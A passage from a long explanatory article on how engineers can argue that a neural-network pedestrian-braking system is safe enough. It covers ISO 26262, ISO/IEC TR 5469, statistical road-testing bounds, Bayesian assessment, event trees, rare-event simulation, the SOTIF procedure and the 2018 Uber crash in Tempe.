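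That comparison is rough, because a braking car captures many successive images of the same pedestrian. If it failed to detect the pedestrian in 1 per cent of images and the failures were independent, the probability of five failures in a row would be 10⁻¹⁰. But low sun can spoil all five images, so the true probability could be anywhere between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 per cent.

### What becomes of the software measures

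If process has to take the place of a number, it matters how much of the process still works for a neural network. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reviewed all 75 software techniques in the first edition of the standard. Of the 34 that apply to individual software units, about 40 per cent made no sense for a learned component, and the rest could be used directly or after some adaptation. The directly usable techniques that ISO highly recommends were mostly those for the lower ASILs, so the standard suited learned components least at the higher ASILs, where the danger is greater.

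#### A complete specification

ISO 26262 assumes complete specifications, but the network's requirement is only to "detect every person". ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, illustrates the difficulty with a car that must detect all pedestrians. Engineers must cover every form a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair. The Bureau of Indian Standards reissued the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

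Partial specifications are possible. Salay and colleagues suggest a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which would let engineers discard some false detections. The rule can exclude a lamp post, but it can't make the network detect a pedestrian in glare. TR 5469 also mentions industrial standards that divide person detection into measurable steps, where a certain number of pixels or measurements must return a value within a set tolerance. A tester can check this, although it is a simpler question than whether a person is there.

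#### Code review

Reviewers can still inspect the program that runs the network, which is ordinary code, but they can't inspect the weights in the same way. Some of ISO's coding rules are meaningless for weights, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Salay and colleagues proposed that ISO state the intent of each rule instead, which in this case is to make the software clear to its readers. That would remove the bias towards conventional programming languages, but someone would still have to find a way to make millions of weights clear.

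*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) estimates how much of ISO 26262's software process depends on having a specification and an interpretable network. It weights the standard's 83 software methods by how strongly ISO recommends each. If engineers have a specification but can't interpret the network, they lose about three quarters of the verification methods, which check the design and code, but almost none of the testing methods. If they can interpret the network but have no specification, they lose about half of each. The braking network has both problems, and the paper gives no figure for that case.

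#### Structural coverage

Testers of conventional code record which lines and branches their tests have executed. The comparison in the braking code has two branches, so two tests cover it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a larger example, in which neural networks track objects by radar, lidar and camera, and a conventional program votes among the three results. The voting program is rated ASIL B, and its engineers must analyse the code and test every line and branch. For the networks, they use ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles.

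Full code coverage of a network is easy to achieve and means very little. The program performs largely the same multiplications and additions for every image, so processing one picture of an empty street can execute nearly all of the code.

The nearest substitute is coverage of the test data. TR 5469 suggests checking whether the data include every dangerous situation from the hazard analysis, all reasonable variations of it, and enough diverse examples of each. Engineers should also check that the network's output is stable across images that people would group together. Testing every combination of conditions is impossible, so one option is to test each pair of conditions at least once. Ten attributes with three values each have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs of values. Engineers still have to choose the attributes, and they may leave out one that matters, such as clothing colour.

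#### Tracing a requirement to code

Suppose the engineers learn about the raincoats and add 5,000 images of them to the training data. They can trace the new requirement to those images but no further, because no particular group of weights handles raincoats. TR 5469 adds that engineers can't test the remedy for each risk separately. In conventional software they usually can, because they design the safety measures not to interfere with one another.

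#### The gap since 2017

The second edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, did not close this gap. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Pavlitska et al., 2026) compares how various standards cover five limitations of deep networks, including poor generalisation and lack of robustness, and finds that ISO 26262 covers none of them.

The 40 per cent figure may even be too generous. Salay and colleagues counted boundary value analysis, which tests on either side of a boundary between classes of input, as directly applicable because it doesn't depend on how a component works inside. But testers learn little from it when they don't know where the network's boundaries are.

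### A battery estimator that fits better

Some learned components suit the process much better. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) studies a neural network that estimates the remaining charge in an electric car's battery from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the cabin.

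The team, from the Swedish research institute RISE, treated the network as a sensor. ISO 26262 lists the typical ways a sensor fails: its signal may go out of range, shift by a constant amount, stick at one value or oscillate. It also lists safety mechanisms for sensors, and the team matched each mechanism with tests. They assigned part of the responsibility to a simple conventional monitor that can block the network's output when voltage and temperature indicate danger. Using a network also raised concerns about whether its training data were good enough and whether they would stay valid over time.

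They then tested how an existing network, which makes each estimate from 300 successive measurements, reacted to corrupted inputs. In each run, they forced a single bit in one of the three signals to stay at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle, as a permanent hardware fault might. Faults in the voltage signal caused the largest errors and faults in the temperature signal the smallest. However, bits stuck at 0 changed the temperature data more than the other two signals, so engineers who looked only at the inputs would have misjudged which faults mattered.

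An ordinary range check could catch some of the worst faults. The software scales each input to lie between 0 and 1. In the voltage signal, the eleventh bit had the largest effect when stuck at 1. This fault turns a value of 0.3 into 1.2, which is clearly invalid. A range check would not flag the image of the woman in the glare, because all its pixels are valid.

The estimator has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so a small input space can't be the reason it fits. Each input consists of three signals over 300 steps, or 900 numbers. If each number could take 1,000 values, there would be 10^2,700 possible inputs.

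Having only three signals helps because engineers can vary current and temperature in a laboratory much more thoroughly than they can vary a street. More importantly, they can measure the charge that flows in and out of a battery and compare it with the estimate, so "within 3 per cent of the true charge" would be a complete requirement. They also know from the physics which simple quantities indicate danger, so a monitor can work with voltage and temperature alone. Reducing the braking car's camera to 100 pixels would make its input space much smaller, but engineers would still lack a definition of a person.

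ISO and IEC make a similar distinction in the introduction to TR 5469. Engineers can show that a model is compatible with functional safety when a known scientific relationship connects the inputs to the behaviour, but this is hard to show when the phenomenon is too complex for such a relationship.

The battery study gives stronger evidence that a neural network can fit into the functional-safety process than that the resulting system is safe. The network's training data covered only six discharge cycles and no charging, although the worst hazard arises during charging. The team had not yet evaluated the monitor. If the monitor reads the same faulty voltage signal as the network, one stuck bit could cause errors in both.

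### TR 5469 and its successor

TR 5469 offers engineers a way to sort AI components before they choose methods. It has three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the component using existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: no known methods achieve it.

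A second scale describes how the component is used, from level A1, where it can make automated decisions within a safety-related system, to level D, where it can't affect the safety function. Parts of one system can belong to different classes. For example, the code libraries that run a network can be Class I while the network itself is Class II or III. Except at level D, the scheme covers only components that stop learning before they enter service, as the braking network does.

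One of the report's worked examples, similar to the braking car, is a car whose camera images go to a deep neural network. The report rates the network A1 and Class II. It starts from desirable properties, such as engineers being able to specify what a pedestrian looks like, and then gives methods for each. For labelling, for example, two people might label every image independently and a third might relabel a random 10 per cent.

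These precautions are sensible, but the example doesn't show that they reduce the risk enough to justify Class II rather than Class III. The car in the example also has lidar and radar, whereas the braking car relies on one camera alone, so engineers would find it harder to defend a Class II rating for the braking car.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, that will contain them. They first planned a single document but deleted that project in May 2024 (stage code 20.98), according to ISO/IEC's project entry, and the work now has three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice from February 2025, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside the existing functional-safety standards. Part 2 provides guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 gives examples.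 The latest stage listed for Part 3, in ISO/IEC's entry of 11 April 2026, is the close of comments on the committee draft, which the national standards bodies can still change before publication.

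## Setting a target failure rate and testing against it before release

In the probabilistic paradigm, engineers set a target failure rate for the whole car, whereas functional safety provides none for the braking network. They then test whether the car meets the target, which doesn't require a list of the ways it may fail.

Setting a target failure rate requires deciding what to count. In this example, the event is a collision with a pedestrian caused by the car braking too late or not at all, and the illustrative target is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in ten million hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would have such a collision about once every three years. If a pedestrian enters a car's path and forces it to brake once every ten hours, the target allows one failure in a million such cases.

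### Why the test takes three divided by the target

If collisions occur at random at a rate of p per hour, the probability of driving t hours without one is e^(−pt). The test should be long enough that a car with an unacceptable rate is unlikely to pass by luck. For 95 per cent confidence, e^(−pt) must be at most 0.05, so pt must be at least ln 20, or about 3. The test therefore requires 3/p hours without a collision. For a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, that is 3 × 10⁷ hours, or ten years for the fleet of 1,000 cars.

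This means that a car with a rate of p or worse would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record, not that the car has a 95 per cent probability of being safe enough. Even a car ten times safer than the target has a 26 per cent chance of at least one collision in 3/p hours. After one collision the engineers need 4.7/p hours in total, which would take the fleet 16 years, and after two they need 6.3/p hours, which would take 21 years.

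*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the best-known version of this calculation, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It calculates that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

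Less serious events are much easier to test for. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the 3/p rule gives a test of about 4 million miles. Fleets have grown since 2016, and robotaxi operators such as Waymo now publish crash rates, but those rates come from cars already in service. Testing a car for 3 × 10⁷ hours on public roads would amount to releasing it. If its true rate were exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour, it would hit three people on average during the test.

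### Starting from a belief about the car

Bayesian inference can take into account what engineers know before the test, which the 3/p rule ignores. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate (the prior) and updates these probabilities as the test results come in. But nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate, and when the test produces no failures, the updated probabilities depend heavily on the prior.

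Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to driverless cars. For a test without failures, it works as follows:

1. The assessor states one belief they can defend, which is that with probability θ the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. This goal is much stricter than the rate p they want to claim.
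2. They consider every prior that agrees with this belief.
3. They pick the one that leaves them least confident after the test. It puts probability θ on ε itself and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. A rate far above p would probably have caused a failure during the test, but a rate just above p is hard to tell from an acceptable one.
4. They update on t hours without failure. If ε is negligible, a good car is certain to produce this record, and a bad one produces it with probability e^(−pt). The confidence that the rate is acceptable is then θ/(θ + (1 − θ)e^(−pt)).
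5. They set this to 0.95 and solve for t, which gives pt = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ).

| Prior confidence θ | Failure-free hours needed | For p = 10⁻⁷ per hour | Time for 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75/p | 7.5 million | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 | 2.9/p | 29 million | 9.8 years |
| 0.1 | 5.1/p | 51 million | 17 years |

A strong prior cuts the required test driving by three quarters, but a prior of 0.5 saves almost nothing, and a prior below about 0.49 requires more driving than the 3/p rule. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for Kalra and Paddock's case. With a goal of cars 100 times safer than human drivers, the required distance fell from 275 million miles to 69 million for θ = 0.9 and rose to 476 million for θ = 0.1.

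The saving also requires the goal to be far stricter than the claim. If ε is half of p, the amount of failure-free driving required for θ = 0.9 doubles to 1.5/p. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than ε.

With θ = 0.9, the formula requires about 190 million miles without a death to support a claim of at most 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile. Zhao and colleagues calculated that one death raises the total to 3.9 billion miles. Under the stated belief, the good car could be so safe that it would almost never kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence that this car is not the good one.

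### What could justify a prior of 0.9

For conventional safety systems, assessors can check what fraction of earlier systems that passed the same checks turned out, after long service, to be free of dangerous faults. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) also lists formal analysis of the code and improvements in development methods as possible evidence.

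The braking network has little of this kind of evidence. It has no specification for a formal analysis to check, and no large group of similar networks has been in service for decades. One comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets found persistent errors, so research on these detectors gives more reason for doubt than for confidence.

Zhao and colleagues get their high prior largely from outside the network. They suggest a simple safety channel, such as one that stops the car, that uses no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise combines the measured performance of the AI components with any additional guards, but the braking car has no such guard.

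Another possible source is learning theory. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed using generalisation error bounds. With a chosen probability, a network's true error rate is no higher than such a bound, which is its error on the training data plus a term that typically depends on the network's complexity. This would give assessors a number without requiring them to list the causes of failure. But Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that the bounds for deep networks were still wrong by orders of magnitude. The bounds also assume that the training images come from the same distribution as those captured on the road. Adding near misses to the training data, as the paper recommends, may violate that assumption.

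For this car, then, a θ of 0.9 would be little more than an opinion. Formal interviews with experts can make it more consistent and easier to scrutinize, but they can't supply the missing evidence. Without an independent safety channel, the engineers should plan for close to 3/p.

### Records that don't give the type of failure

A calculation designed to be cautious can still be too optimistic if the failure records lack detail. Kizito Salako and Rabiu Tsoho Muhammad showed this in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026). They modelled a monitor that examines each action a driverless car is about to take and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can intervene needlessly (a false positive) or let a dangerous action through (a false negative).

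The assessor wants 95 per cent confidence that the combined probability of error is below some bound, and starts out 90 per cent confident that this probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision. The hypothetical data are a long run of correct decisions, then one failure, then more correct decisions.

Until the failure, it makes no difference whether the records distinguish the two kinds of error. Suppose the failure comes after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. An assessor who knows only that something failed needs roughly 10¹⁰ more correct decisions to return to 95 per cent confidence, while one who knows which kind of error it was needs about 10¹³. If each car makes ten decisions a second, the fleet of 1,000 cars would take five weeks in the first case and 93 years in the second.

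Even the 93-year figure holds only if the assessor also believes that neither kind of error can have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. If the assessor can set a minimum only for the two probabilities combined, their confidence falls to zero after the failure, and no amount of failure-free driving restores it.

An assessor who is 90 per cent confident that the braking network's total error rate is tiny may also believe that a network this good sometimes brakes for shadows but never misses a person. If the network then misses a person, the assessor must conclude that its error rate isn't tiny. An assessor with the same beliefs whose log records only "one failure" can't draw this conclusion, so the less detailed log leaves them more confident.

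Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, had already stressed that whether a prior is conservative depends on the data, the statistical model and the claim. When records are incomplete, they calculate the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest. For example, two unlabelled failures could be two misses, two needless interventions or one of each.

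Better records would avoid the problem, but they are hard to produce. After the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't, so engineers have to reconstruct this from the log, usually by simulation. The 2026 model assumes they always judge correctly.

### Calculating the rate with an event tree

Engineers who can't wait ten years can try to calculate the rate instead. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often different accidents will happen and how serious they will be. One of its main tools is the event tree, which starts with an initiating event, such as a person stepping into the car's path, and branches wherever events could go more than one way. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each path, then add up the results for the paths that end in harm.

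Suppose that 2 per cent of the demands on the braking car occur in low sun, where the network is a thousand times more likely to miss the person, and that half the people it misses jump clear. All the numbers in this tree are invented:

| Light | Demands per hour | Chance of a miss | Chance she can't get clear | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.098 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
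| Low sun | 0.002 | 10⁻³ | 0.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total rate is about 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about ten times the target, and low sun accounts for 95 per cent of it. If the car stayed off the road in low sun, the rate would fall to about half the target. A road test would take far longer to reveal this, because it would have to run until a few collisions had occurred.

The tree also shows where testing could be quicker. To support the 10⁻³ figure for low sun, engineers need about 3,000 demands without a miss, which they could stage on a test track with dummies. For ordinary light they need three million, which at one demand every ten hours means about 30 million hours of driving, as much as before. The tree also includes only the conditions people think to list, so if nobody adds a branch for yellow raincoats, the calculated rate will be too low.

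Kodiak, an American developer of driverless trucks, uses this approach. Smith's *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, which Robotics and Automation News (2026) reprinted in June, describes a risk assessment with three factors: how often the truck meets a type of situation, how likely a collision then is, and how severe it would be. Kodiak's engineers compare the results with those for human drivers in similar conditions. They also estimate the uncertainty in each result, so a lack of evidence counts against the truck.

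Kodiak finds new failures with BreakPoint, a tool that adds realistic errors to the signals inside the simulated driving system and searches for errors that lead to a collision. Using it, Kodiak found that perception could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles in its industrial operating domain. The company estimates that it would have taken tens of thousands of miles of driving to encounter this situation once on the road, while BreakPoint found it in minutes.

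This is good evidence that the search saves time, but much weaker evidence about the rarest dangers, since Americans drive about 92 million miles per road death. Smith gives no collision rates, uncertainty ranges or human baselines, so outsiders can't check the assessment. Kodiak says its safety case for driverless long-haul trucks was 93 per cent complete at the end of August 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak*. That figure measures progress towards a launch planned for the end of the year, not risk.

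### Simulating rare failures

Simulation can replace some of the driving, but if a failure happens once in a million runs, engineers need many millions of runs to estimate its probability well. Rare-event methods can produce a good estimate with far fewer runs.

With importance sampling, engineers could raise the share of low-sun runs from 2 to 50 per cent. They would then weight each low-sun run by 2/50, or 0.04, and every other run by 98/50, or 1.96. At the miss rates in the table, a million runs with the original 2 per cent share would produce about 21 misses and an estimate with a standard error of about 22 per cent. A million runs with the 50 per cent share would produce about 500 misses and a standard error of about 8 per cent. Most of the remaining error comes from the few misses in ordinary light, each of which counts 49 times as much as a miss in low sun.

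So the method works badly when engineers concentrate on the wrong conditions. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, describes the same problem. If the sampling largely misses one region of failures, a few runs can receive enormous weights and the estimate can collapse, even though the sampling produces more failures overall. If the simulation contains no yellow raincoats, the estimate may look precise and still be too low.

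Subset simulation divides a rare event into a series of more common ones, as *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains. Engineers might first find runs in which a car stops within 5 metres of a person, then vary those runs to find some that stop within 3 metres, and continue until some end in a collision. If one run in ten passes each stage, six stages reach a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, that takes about 6,000 runs, whereas ordinary simulation would need ten million to produce about ten collisions.

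In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners said that they already use similar techniques, but that the curse of dimensionality limits these too. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) presents a newer method that accurately estimated failure probabilities down to 10⁻⁵ in numerical examples. The target for the braking car is ten times lower, at 10⁻⁶ per demand.

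Other methods search for failures without estimating how common they are. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests two of them on the path-planning software of a commercial driverless truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of its position. Ordinary simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which by the 3/p rule shows only that fewer than about one run in 670 ends in a collision.

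The first method, adaptive stress testing, trains a program to choose errors that cause a collision and are as likely as possible. After training, 95 per cent of 300 runs ended in a collision, but the collisions all followed a similar pattern. The second method trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and came from more likely errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

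Neither percentage is a failure rate, because both methods deliberately search for failures. The size of the position errors also came from an assumed specification rather than measurements of a real sensor. For the braking car, the type of error is a bigger problem. When glare hides the woman on the kerb, the network doesn't report her at all, and a simulation that only shifts positions would never produce that failure.

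*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that their results reflect the real world. A failure rate measured in simulation for the braking network would need evidence that both the simulated images and the simulated traffic are realistic.

### Different roads and a changing world

The main advantage of counting failures on the road is that it covers causes nobody has thought of. The 3/p rule depends only on the total failure rate, so it works equally well for a car with 10 types of dangerous surprise and one with 100,000.

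But that total holds only for a particular mix of conditions. Suppose 0.5 per cent of demands occur in low sun in summer and 2 per cent in winter. With the miss rates in the table, the same car has 3 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour in summer and 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ in winter. Engineers who tested only in summer would underestimate the winter rate by a factor of 3.5, however many hours they drove. *CUBICS* (2026) therefore estimates the reliability of learned components separately for each situation. Engineers can then weight the results by how often the car meets each situation, if they know which situations matter.

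Engineers can reuse only some of their evidence when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult scenarios make up 9 per cent of the total in summer and 14 per cent in winter. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levelled off as the winter evidence grew. Engineers moving from summer to winter couldn't start from the belief that the new conditions are no more dangerous.

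Conditions can also change while the car stays on the same streets. If electric scooters become popular, people will enter the car's path faster and in a different posture, and earlier test hours will be weaker evidence of the current risk. The claim therefore needs an expiry date, or continued monitoring to show that the conditions still hold.

### Tests that depend on one another

The formula e^(−pt) also assumes that what happens in one hour doesn't affect the chance of failure in the next, but real failures tend to cluster. A hundred cars driving through the same city during the same overcast week provide much less evidence than a hundred cars driving in varied weather, even though they record as many hours.

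Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out what a cautious assessor can conclude when test results may be correlated. Their model adds an unknown, the probability that one failure directly follows another. The assessor may believe that the tests are probably independent while giving some probability to failures clustering.

If the assessor has any such doubt, a long run without failures can eventually lower their confidence. In the extreme case, a bad system either always fails or never fails, depending on its starting conditions, so it is almost as likely to pass a million tests in a row as to pass one. A good system with a small but constant failure rate would probably fail eventually, so an extremely long clean run starts to count as evidence that the system is bad. In practice, such a run may mean that the tests were too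 easy or that nobody noticed the failures.

Even a small doubt can prevent the assessor from reaching the required confidence. Suppose they are 90 per cent confident that the system is perfect, and give a 5 per cent probability to clustering. Salako and Zhao's formula for an unlimited clean run gives a maximum of about 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or 94.7 per cent, just short of the required 95. A perfect system is the most favourable case, and nobody expects a learned component to be perfect. More hours of the same testing can't raise this limit, so engineers have to vary the conditions and check that their logs capture failures.

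### What a software update does to the evidence

A new software version may have a different failure rate even in identical conditions. Kaindl and Kramer point out that IEC 61508's guidance on estimating software failure probabilities from operating experience applies only to exactly the same software. If the engineers retrain the braking network every month, the fleet of 1,000 cars drives only 250,000 hours on each version. Under the 3/p rule, that is enough to support a claimed failure rate no lower than 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 120 times the target, no matter how many years the programme lasts.

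Engineers usually have reasons to think the new version is at least as good as the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much this reduces the testing needed when the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that it matches human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident of this, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80 per cent it needs 170 million.

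The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed. The assessor had a strong prior belief in the old version, but believes in the new one only because of how it compares with the old. More clean miles on the old version can't remove the assessor's 20 per cent doubt about whether the update avoided making things worse. If retraining can undo a network's correct answers, even 80 per cent confidence in the update needs justification.

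Some developers might argue that a simple, unchanged safety channel keeps the overall failure rate roughly constant when the network changes. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, accept this only as a first approximation, because a new network fails in different situations, which the channel may handle less well.

Engineers also cannot rely on a falling number of disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver takes over from the car during testing. As the car improves, drivers may come to trust it and pay less attention. They may then miss some of the moments when they should have intervened, so the number of disengagements would fall faster than the danger.

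## Searching for triggering conditions with the SOTIF procedure

Road testing can show how often a car fails. Engineers who follow the SOTIF procedure also want to know in which conditions it fails, so that they can improve the car or keep it out of those conditions.

### Four areas and a loop

In ISO 21448, engineers sort scenarios into four areas by whether they know about the scenario and whether the system can behave hazardously in it. This table uses the numbering from *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025), with examples from the braking car.

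| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a man crosses at noon in plain view | Area 2: a woman steps off the kerb in low sun |
| Unknown | Area 4: a stilt walker nobody thought of, whom the network detects anyway | Area 3: a yellow raincoat, before anyone notices the problem |

The SOTIF procedure is meant to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. Engineers have to discover a scenario in Area 3 before they can fix it, so it passes through Area 2 before it reaches Area 1. Area 2 therefore tends to grow during a successful search, and a short list of known dangers may only mean that the search was not thorough.

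Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, go through the standard clause by clause. In outline, engineers do the following:

1. Specify the function, its operational design domain and how the car should drive.
2. Identify the hazards, rate them, and set acceptance criteria for the risk.
3. Look for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and estimate how likely the hazards are.
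4. Modify the system if the risk is too high, and go back to the specification.
5. Verify that the system copes with the known hazardous scenarios.
6. Validate it by looking for unknown ones.
7. Evaluate the residual risk, release the system if the risk is acceptable, and keep watching for new problems in use.

A bad result in step 5, 6 or 7 also sends them back to step 4.

Step 3 requires distinguishing two kinds of insufficiency. A specification is insufficient if a system that met it perfectly would still be dangerous, for example because the required detection range is too short for the speed of the road. Performance is insufficient if the requirement is right but the system can't meet it, for example because the detector misses too many obstacles. More training may fix insufficient performance, but it can't add a missing requirement.

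A triggering condition has to affect the system's input. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that an obstacle's colour changes the camera image but not the harm in a collision, whereas road grip affects only the harm. Engineers looking for reasons why the network misses people can therefore ignore grip, but they need it to work out how bad a miss would be.

They also have to consider how long an error lasts. Suppose the braking network can normally detect a pedestrian from 40 metres. The car needs 16.3 metres to stop, so it has 23.7 metres, or 1.7 seconds, to spare. At 30 images a second, the network could miss her in 50 consecutive images and the car could still stop in time. If it missed her in the next 15 as well, the car would hit her at about 32 km/h. The share of images in which the network misses somebody is therefore a poor measure of this danger. Czarnecki and Kuwajima work backwards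 from dangerous vehicle behaviour to the sequences of errors that could cause it, and set upper limits on how often those sequences may occur.

### Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

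The car had radar, lidar and cameras, and it first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software switched between classifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it switched, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could sometimes predict that a person would cross between crosswalks, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

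Uber had limited how hard and how abruptly the software could brake. Within those limits, a car at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, so it had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before it would reach her. The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for another second because Uber, concerned about false alarms, had designed it to do so. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

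The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, while the omission of jaywalkers, the discarded positions and the one-second delay were part of the design.

Jaywalkers were a known scenario, though. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told the investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber even used dummies as jaywalkers when it trained its operators, but the design didn't reflect this knowledge. Before searching for unusual cases, engineers can ask the test drivers what they see every day.

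The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber had relied on the operator to compensate for the software's limits. The braking car has no operator, so its engineers would have to address such limits through the design.

Uber later changed the software so that it treats jaywalking as a possible goal for a pedestrian, keeps an object's earlier positions when the classification changes, and brakes without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The car's factory-fitted emergency brake might also have saved her, but Uber had switched it off while its software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements,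 assuming ideal sensors, and the factory system avoided a collision in 17. These results are good evidence about this crash and others very like it, which is what engineers need for step 5, but they provide almost no evidence about Area 3.

### Low sun, a wheelchair and a parked van

The three cases below need quite different modifications, even though they look alike in an accident report. In each, the braking car hits somebody it should have stopped for.

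Low sun exposes a performance insufficiency. The requirement to detect people by day is reasonable, but the camera can't produce a usable image in glare. Engineers first have to describe the triggering condition precisely, perhaps as the sun standing less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 20 degrees of the car's direction of travel. They can then fit a better camera, add a radar, or exclude the condition from the operational design domain. The car could enforce that exclusion by calculating the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, but it would have to avoid some streets on winter afternoons. It would still be exposed to sunlight reflected from a glass building, which the calculation doesn't cover. Once somebody notices this condition, it also belongs in Area 2.

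When a network misses a person in a wheelchair, the kind of insufficiency depends on what the engineers told the people who labelled the images. If the instructions were to draw boxes around people standing or walking, a network that ignores wheelchair users is behaving as specified, and the specification is insufficient. If the instructions included wheelchair users and the network still misses one in 50, its performance is insufficient. Changing the operational design domain doesn't help, because nobody can keep wheelchair users off city streets, and a car that can't recognise them can't detect that it has left its domain. The engineers have to correct the instructions, relabel the old images, collect new ones and retrain the network. Then they have to repeat the earlier tests, in case retraining has broken something that used to work.

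Retraining the network can't help it detect a person behind a parked van, because the camera receives no light from her until she steps out. If she does so 8 metres ahead of the car, the car will hit her at 36 km/h even if the network is perfect. The vehicle-level specification is insufficient because it has no rule for driving past places where somebody may be hidden. To stop within 8 metres, the car must be travelling at no more than 35 km/h, or 29 km/h if the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act. If she might appear only 4 metres ahead, the limit with the same delay is 19 km/h. Slowing to walking pace beside every parked van would be safer still, but few people would want to ride in such a car, so somebody has to decide how much of this risk is acceptable.

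### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

An acceptance criterion is the amount of risk that may remain, and a validation target is the amount of testing that would support a claim that the criterion has been met. Engineers commonly derive the criterion from one of three principles, which can lead to very different tests. The numbers below are invented.

The simplest principle is that the car should pose no more risk than people accept today. If human drivers on the same streets hit a pedestrian once in two million hours, the car may do so at a rate of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The 3/p rule then gives a validation target of six million hours without such a collision.

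A positive risk balance means that total harm falls, even if one kind of harm rises. If human drivers injure 5 pedestrians and 20 people in rear-end collisions per ten million hours, a car that injures 1 pedestrian and 23 people in rear-end collisions over the same number of hours would have a positive risk balance, with 24 injuries instead of 25. The total can also fall while injuries to pedestrians rise, which is why Koopman and Widen want separate constraints.

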